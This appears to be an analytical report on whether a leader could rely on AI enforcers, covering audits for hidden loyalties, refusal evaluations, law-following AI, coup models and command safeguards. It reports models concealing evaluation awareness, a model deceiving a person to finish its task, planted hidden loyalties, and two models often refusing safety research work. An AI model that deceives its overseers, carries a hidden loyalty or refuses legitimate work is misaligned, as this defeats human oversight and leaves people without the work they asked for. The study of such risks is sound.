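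Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method also helped AI auditors investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, even without access to the model's training data. That is encouraging for a leader who fears that an AI has a hidden loyalty. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly found that studying a model's individual neurons, the small units inside it, helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in the model.

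In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a model's written reasoning may become less informative as more of its thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

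The tools can also produce false findings. In the Mythos 5 incident, they gave only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match what was happening inside it, and Anthropic trusts them less than the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions. A hidden loyalty might not appear in an enforcer's activations during an ordinary arrest. It might appear only when the rival gave his order, which could leave supervisors a few seconds to react.

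A ruler who rents his enforcers from a foreign company can't look inside them unless the company lets him. If he has the models himself, he needs specialists to read them, and most of his fifty supervisors would have to trust the specialists' findings. The two models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to explain another model both began as copies of it. Training gave them a different task, so their shared origin doesn't show that they would hide its misconduct, but a leader worried about collusion would want to test for it.

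### Refusing authoritarian requests

An AI that openly refuses orders is the easiest kind to audit, though it may be the kind a leader least wants. For *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios in which someone asked for help gaining undue control over other people, for example through surveillance or disinformation. The models refused inconsistently. AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet compared a sample of their scores with human judgements. He tested the versions available to ordinary users, and notes that the head of an AI company or a government might be able to change a model to suit himself.

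Inconsistent refusal is weak protection for the public, because it may not happen when it is needed. It also leaves a leader unsure which orders his force will carry out, as rulers have long been with human soldiers. But soldiers usually refuse one by one or unit by unit, which gives a ruler time to replace them or change his orders. If all his enforcers were copies of one model and one of them refused an order on principle, thousands might refuse it at the same moment.

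An AI can refuse work without being dishonest about it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused the work. In AISI's security incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 kept working on its assigned task and deceived someone to complete it.

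A leader who tested his enforcers only for honesty could therefore end up with a force that truthfully told him it would not arrest his opponents. If he tested only for obedience, the force might arrest them all and lie about how it did so. Training one quality might not improve the other and could even damage it. For example, punishing every refusal might teach enforcers to accept orders and then quietly fail to carry them out. The leader's supervisors would probably miss this, whereas they could see an open refusal.

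Hall gives arguments for and against models refusing requests. The argument for refusal is that, as AI does more of people's work, models without good values could become tools for anyone who wants to do harm. The argument against is that a request to streamline the moderation of online posts might be legitimate administration or censorship, depending on circumstances the model can't see. Models that refused everything that might be misused would be useless for much ordinary government work, and private companies would be deciding what an elected government may ask for. Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He wants models to get better at recognising what they are helping to build, and democratic institutions to decide what the models should do about it.

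### AI that puts the law above its user

The robot soldiers in Forethought's scenario had no rule for conflicts between the law and the head of state. O'Keefe and colleagues propose one in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their users but refuse illegal orders, and should obey a broad set of legal rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Language models can already read laws and reason about them, so programmers would not have to translate every rule into code.

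A leader with such enforcers could still choose policies and command his forces, but he could not have a judge arrested without legal grounds. This partly answers Hall's worry about private companies, because legislatures and courts would set the limits. Those limits would also give the public a clearer standard than an AI company's list of values. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment with suppliers, two models always obeyed the law whatever the fine, so at least some models can obey the law when little is at stake.

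The most obvious objection is that rulers can change the law. A leader who controls parliament could first make the arrest legal, and law-following enforcers might then carry it out more thoroughly than human police would. An AI that followed only the law would obey a lawful but monstrous order that a human soldier could refuse. Supporters could reply that changing a law takes time and usually happens in public, so opponents would have at least some warning. They could also train an AI to refuse certain acts even when they are legal, but someone would have to decide which acts.

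The law may also be unclear when it matters most. Suppose two politicians both claim to have won an election and each orders the enforcers to arrest the other. An AI that chose between them would be deciding who governed the country. Waiting for a court might favour whoever already held power, and the court itself might be divided. A human army would have the same problem, but its officers could disagree, whereas copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion.

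An AI also needs accurate facts to apply the law correctly. A core could falsely tell its enforcers that a journalist was a foreign agent or that a court had approved her arrest. Mythos 5's biased reasoning is a further reason for doubt, since the model repeatedly found invalid grounds for treating real people as simulated, and these always favoured continuing with its task. An enforcer that reasoned this way might know the law and still persuade itself that every order it received was legal.

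Anyone who can retrain the AI could remove its respect for the law, and a core planning to seize power illegally would have a strong reason to. The proposal is therefore more promising as a condition for selling AI to armies and police forces than as something a core would choose for itself. Outside inspectors would check that the buyer hadn't altered the AI. The proposal would be weakest in a country whose leader had trained his own enforcers and could keep inspectors out.

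### What would settle the matter

Hidden loyalties are the hardest of these problems to test for, because nobody knows how many there are to find. Researchers could plant them in some laboratory models, leave others clean, and ask auditors to identify the affected ones without being told which they are. The auditors would have to catch all of 29 affected models to show with 95% confidence that they can catch at least 90% of such loyalties. They would also have to clear nearly all the clean models, since a ruler can't replace his whole police force after every false alarm. Even auditors who made no mistakes in this test might miss a loyalty planted by someone more skilled, or aims that arose by accident.

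An AI company could measure how much evaluation awareness matters by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with a random sample of its ordinary work, drawn after the work is done. If careful reviewers found three cases of misconduct in 3,000 tests and 30 in 3,000 real tasks, the tests would clearly be understating misconduct. A company could do this safely with office work, where most misconduct can be put right, but it could not ethically do it with an armed force. Good behaviour in an office would be only limited evidence of how a model would behave in an armed force.

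Refusal would be easier to measure. Once lawyers had agreed on which orders were lawful, independent testers could give each new model the same mix of lawful and unlawful orders, then count the unlawful ones it accepted and the lawful ones it refused. They would need to repeat the test whenever the owner retrained the model. They should also watch the model carry out long simulated tasks, because Mythos 5's answers about its conduct were much better than its actual conduct.

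## Loyalty within the core and checks on its orders

Even if the AI enforcers never lied or refused an order, the leader would still depend on fifty people who could do both. These people would know how the force worked, what its records contained and how to change its instructions, so they might be able to take control of it if they turned against him.

### Guards who can overthrow the ruler

A force strong enough to defeat a ruler's enemies is usually strong enough to overthrow the ruler too. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Coups removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

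In their model, a ruler appoints a general and decides how strong to make his army. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and the winner then faces an outside threat, such as an invasion or a rebellion. Let S be the strength of the army, T the strength of the threat, and 1 the strength of the ruler's own guard. A side of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He has to survive the outside threat to enjoy either position, so he attempts a coup if:

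S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c > b × S/(S + T)

McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. Suppose the army is four times as strong as the guard. If the threat is as strong as the guard (T = 1), a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 to the general and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so he attempts the coup. If the threat is four times as strong as the guard (T = 4), a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so he stays loyal. A coup doesn't remove the threat, and Mali still faced a Tuareg rebellion after soldiers overthrew its president in 2012.

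A ruler who knew that the threat was small could keep the general loyal by limiting his army to about 2.2 times the strength of the guard. But if the threat was in fact large, that army would have only a 35% chance of defeating it, compared with 50% for the stronger army. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that rulers can prevent coups when they know how serious a threat is, and that the danger comes from guards who know more about the threat than the ruler does. Coups are less common during wars and international crises, when the threat is harder to misjudge. This fits the model, but soldiers at the front may also have fewer chances to plot.

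Members of the core would know more than the leader about both his human opponents and the AI enforcers. If the enforcers seemed likely to turn on whoever commanded them, the core might stay loyal, because anyone who overthrew the leader would face the same danger. Members who privately knew that the enforcers were safe would have less to fear from staging a coup. They would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a frightened leader might give them more power.

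Guards can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of government, and so have little reason to save the old one. In his model, a competent army stays loyal only against a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top. Skilled engineers would be useful to almost any government, so they might do nothing during an uprising, much as Gunitsky expects of digital praetorians.

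### Loyal supervisors or good ones

A leader could try to make betrayal less likely by choosing less able supervisors. McMahon and Slantchev describe a 2011 model in which a competent adviser is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemy is, and therefore when betrayal would be worthwhile. The ruler hires a less competent adviser, who is more loyal and accepts lower pay. He does not hire a completely incompetent adviser, who would waste resources on the wrong threats.

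Egorov and Sonin, the economists who built that model, later argued that repression makes a ruler value loyalty even more, because although it reduces the threat to him, it raises what he would lose if he fell. His decisions then get worse, which leads to more repression.

McMahon and Slantchev dispute that rulers gain by hiring incompetent officers. A general's competence costs the ruler nothing, while soldiers and weapons are expensive, so the ruler does better to appoint the ablest general and give him a smaller army. A leader could similarly choose excellent reviewers and limit their powers, for example by letting them read files and raise alarms but not give orders. It would be harder to limit the powers of the engineers who maintain the monitor, because they need access to it to do their work.

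Poor reviewers would also force the leader to recruit more people. Fifty supervisors who recognise 35% of the bad decisions they read catch as many as 25 who recognise 70%. If each of the fifty had a 1% chance of defecting in a year and each of the 25 had a 2% chance, the two groups would be about equally likely to contain a defector. The leader could therefore accept experts twice as likely to betray him, although a disloyal expert could probably do more damage.

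A shared past may make people more loyal without making them less able. Meng and Paine propose in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion last because their leaders share power with the commanders who fought beside them. The leaders had to delegate to these commanders to win battles, and their long history together makes later promises believable. A core of old comrades might hold together for the same reason, but few of them would know how to audit an AI system. Recently recruited engineers would have the skills but little reason to believe the leader's promises.

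### What rival forces do to coups

Many rulers have divided their armed forces so that no single commander controls all of them. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explains this strategy, called counterbalancing, in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*. A ruler sets up a presidential guard, militarised police force or militia that reports to him separately from the army and has access to the places plotters would need to seize.

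De Bruin compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years for her book *How to Prevent Coups d’État* (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). Coups against rulers with rival forces were less likely to succeed. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin, 2018) finds that this is mainly because the forces give some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than because they make it harder for plotters to coordinate. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* explains that members of a rival force can expect a new regime to disband them. The book's evidence on this includes 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed.

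Rival forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts, however, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Resentment in the army may be the cause, but rulers who already fear a coup may be more likely to create new forces, and De Bruin's data can't separate the two explanations. According to The Strategy Bridge, the risk rose after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but there was no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police.

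Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that led to civil war. Other research is more favourable to anti-coup measures in general. Powell found that they do prevent coups, though authoritarian rulers who relied heavily on these measures while at high risk of a coup were more likely to face an insurgency.

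A leader could buy two AI forces from different companies and have each guard against the other. But De Bruin's explanation of how this kind of counterbalancing works depends on soldiers who fear for their own future. AI enforcers may not care whether a new ruler disbands them, so the leader could lose the main benefit of counterbalancing. An AI force also might not resent a new rival, which would avoid one of the drawbacks. The people in charge of each force would still fear for their future and resent a rival.

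Dividing the force would also divide the core. If 25 error-free supervisors checked each half, they would need six days instead of three to show with 95% confidence that that half's error rate was below 0.1%. The greatest danger to the public would be a failed coup that became a battle between two automated armies.

### Fifty people or ten

Suppose each member of the core has a 1% chance of defecting or leaking in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n members does so is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 39% for fifty people and 10% for ten. But ten people can review only 200 of the 100,000 daily decisions. The table also shows how long each core would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, if 0.1% of decisions were wrong and supervisors recognised 70% of the errors they read.

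| Members | Share of decisions reviewed | Days to find an error | Chance of a defection or leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 43 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 21 | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 4 | 39% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 63% |
| 500 | 10% | less than half a day | 99% |

Even a small core becomes risky over time. Ten people over five years are as likely to produce a defector as fifty people in one year, and fifty people over five years have a 92% chance of producing at least one. These results depend heavily on the invented 1% annual chance that a member defects. For fifty people, the risk over one year would be only 5% if each member's annual chance were 0.1%, and 92% if it were 5%.

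Defections are unlikely to be independent, because members of a core would know one another, share the same fears and see the same signs that the leader was losing. In the extreme case, either all fifty defect or none do, and the chance of any defection is only 1% a year.

A less extreme example shows the same problem. Suppose the whole core changes sides in a crisis one year in 200, and in other years each member independently has a 0.5% chance of defecting. Each person's overall annual risk is still about 1%. The annual chance of at least one defection falls from 39% to 23%, but the chance of losing the whole core rises from practically zero under independence to 0.5%. A leader who had gone years without a defection might therefore be less safe than he thought.

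The harm also depends on who defects. A reviewer who leaked a few files might embarrass the leader, while one of the five people who maintain the monitor could keep the other 45 from seeing what the AIs are doing. The chance that at least one of those five defects within a year is 4.9%. If every change to the monitor needed approval from two of them, a plot would need at least two defectors. The chance of that is about 0.1% if they decide independently, but it would be much higher if two of them were friends who had discussed it.

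### AI that watches the core

The leader might want AI to watch the core as well as carry out its orders. Fifty people are few to monitor, and China has tried something similar with far more. Chen, in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, reports that the Zero Trust system evaluated the work and personal lives of millions of government workers, although it operated in only 30 counties and cities. Local governments began to drop the system in 2019 under pressure from officials.

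China continued to use AI against corruption after the retreat. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* describes how investigators in the city of Suihua used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to search old-age subsidy records in March 2025. They found payments to three dead people and corruption among officials behind the payments. In another case, the model took 72 hours to uncover a bribery network that ran through 20 shell companies, work that would have taken three months by hand.

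China's leaders have encouraged this work. In January 2025, President Xi Jinping called for more anti-corruption tools, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator after AI flagged suspicious bidding for public projects. Officials held back one system in some places, but they did not stop the central government from adopting others. But the newer cases involved subsidies and contracts, and officials may object less to checks on these than to a system that also examines their private lives.

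Members of a core would be better placed to resist than county officials, because the leader would need them and some of them might run the system that watched them. False alarms would also be a problem. If the system wrongly flagged each loyal member on one day in 1,000, it would produce about 18 false alarms a year among fifty people. With a 1% annual risk of defection, the core would have one real defector every two years on average, so at least 97% of the alarms would be false. A leader who dismissed everyone the system flagged could lose about a third of his core each year, and questioning them instead might make loyal people disloyal.

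The AI enforcers should not monitor their supervisors, because a disloyal AI could accuse the supervisors who were best at catching it. If the leader believed the accusations, he would remove his most useful supervisors and keep those who noticed least. He could instead use a weaker model that he trusted, but it might not understand what a skilled engineer was doing. He would also have to review its alarms himself or trust someone else to review them.

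The public has different reasons to worry about such surveillance. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* explains that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't fully see what they think or do, and that AI weakens this protection by combining records once kept in separate systems. Nagawa wants democracies to update the laws that protect officials' independence. Such laws might require a court's permission before a minister could combine officials' tax, travel and telephone records. They would protect officials who refused to help a core take power, but also some who were lazy or corrupt.

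### Safeguards from nuclear command

Governments with nuclear weapons have long had to control overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command and applies them to military AI. One of these, integrity of command, ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders, using cryptographic checks of who sent an order and hardened systems for sending it. In a core, it would stop a hacker or a junior member from impersonating the leader, but it would not stop an unlawful order from the leader himself.

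Containment limits the damage if someone takes over part of the system. It means that no commander or AI system can control more than a limited share of the force, and that the parts do not all have the same weakness. If ten equal units each took orders through a different system, a traitor who controlled one system would have a tenth of the force. This might still be enough for a coup if the other nine units did nothing. Containment also fails if all ten units run copies of the same disloyal model.

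Soundness of command is a check on whether the people at the top should have given an order at all. A government can require more than one party to agree before the force acts, or let subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality. Of the three safeguards, Torges expects commanders to resist only this one, because it limits their own control. Commanders usually have to agree to any such limit, so they can often block it.

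Nuclear practice is also a weak precedent for ensuring soundness at the top. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that US doctrine defines nuclear command as authority exercised by the President. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The chairman also heads the Communist Party.

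Commanders have one selfish reason to accept a second opinion. Integrity checks can prove that an order came from the leader, but not that the AI gave him accurate information. An AI trying to start a massacre could show him false evidence of an armed uprising to get him to give a genuine order. If two other people had to agree after looking at separate evidence, the AI would have to deceive all three.

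### Giving people the power to refuse again

When leaders relied on soldiers to carry out every order, thousands of people could refuse. If AI enforcers replace those soldiers, a law can restore some of this power to refuse by requiring the consent of several people who do not depend on the leader before the force acts, perhaps a judge, a senior officer and someone chosen by the opposition in parliament.

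If each of the three would independently refuse an unlawful order half the time, the order would get through 12.5% of the time when all three must consent and 50% of the time when two are enough, the same as with one person. But requiring all three also makes lawful action harder. If each wrongly refused a lawful order or could not be reached 5% of the time, about 14% of lawful orders would fail, compared with less than 1% if two were enough. A country might therefore require all three to consent to force against its own people and only two for defence against a foreign attack.

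These figures hold only if the three people decide independently. If the leader appointed all three, or held their families hostage, the order might always get through. Three people are also much easier to bribe or arrest than an army, so requiring their consent would restore only part of the old protection. The force would need a technical lock that kept it from acting without their consent and that the leader's engineers could not remove on their own. AI that follows the law would add another check, but copies of one model could all make the same mistake about what the law allowed.

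### What developers and governments could do

Forethought recommends measures that would make it harder for a leader to obtain an obedient force. AI companies should set rules that forbid their models from helping with coups, and models that do AI research should refuse to build in secret loyalties. Outside groups should test whether the models follow the rules, and auditors should examine the models, their training data and their training code. All of this should also be secured against a company's own senior executives.

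Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would limit how far one company's hidden loyalty could spread. If one of three equal suppliers were compromised, two-thirds of the force would be free of that loyalty, but that part of the force would still have to be able and willing to intervene. The limit on any one person would be more powerful, but much harder to apply to a head of state who is also commander-in-chief, because it would have to deny him sole use of forces he nominally commands. This is close to what Torges means by soundness.

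The report also recommends building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. A parliament without its own experts would have to rely on the government's account of what the AI could do and whose orders it followed. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on his way to seizing power. It argues that he could not single-handedly remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service. Others may prevent a clear opportunity for a coup from arising, in which case the leader may never consider attempting one.

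Expert talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but they have not produced a binding treaty. Both the United States and Russia have opposed one.

Even a binding treaty on weapons might not cover most of what AI enforcers do. A system can watch a journalist, freeze her bank account and order her arrest without using a weapon. Rules for such actions would have to come mainly from national laws and government contracts for AI. Legislators will find it easiest to pass these laws before anyone commands such a force, because a leader who already has one can refuse to give up any control over it.
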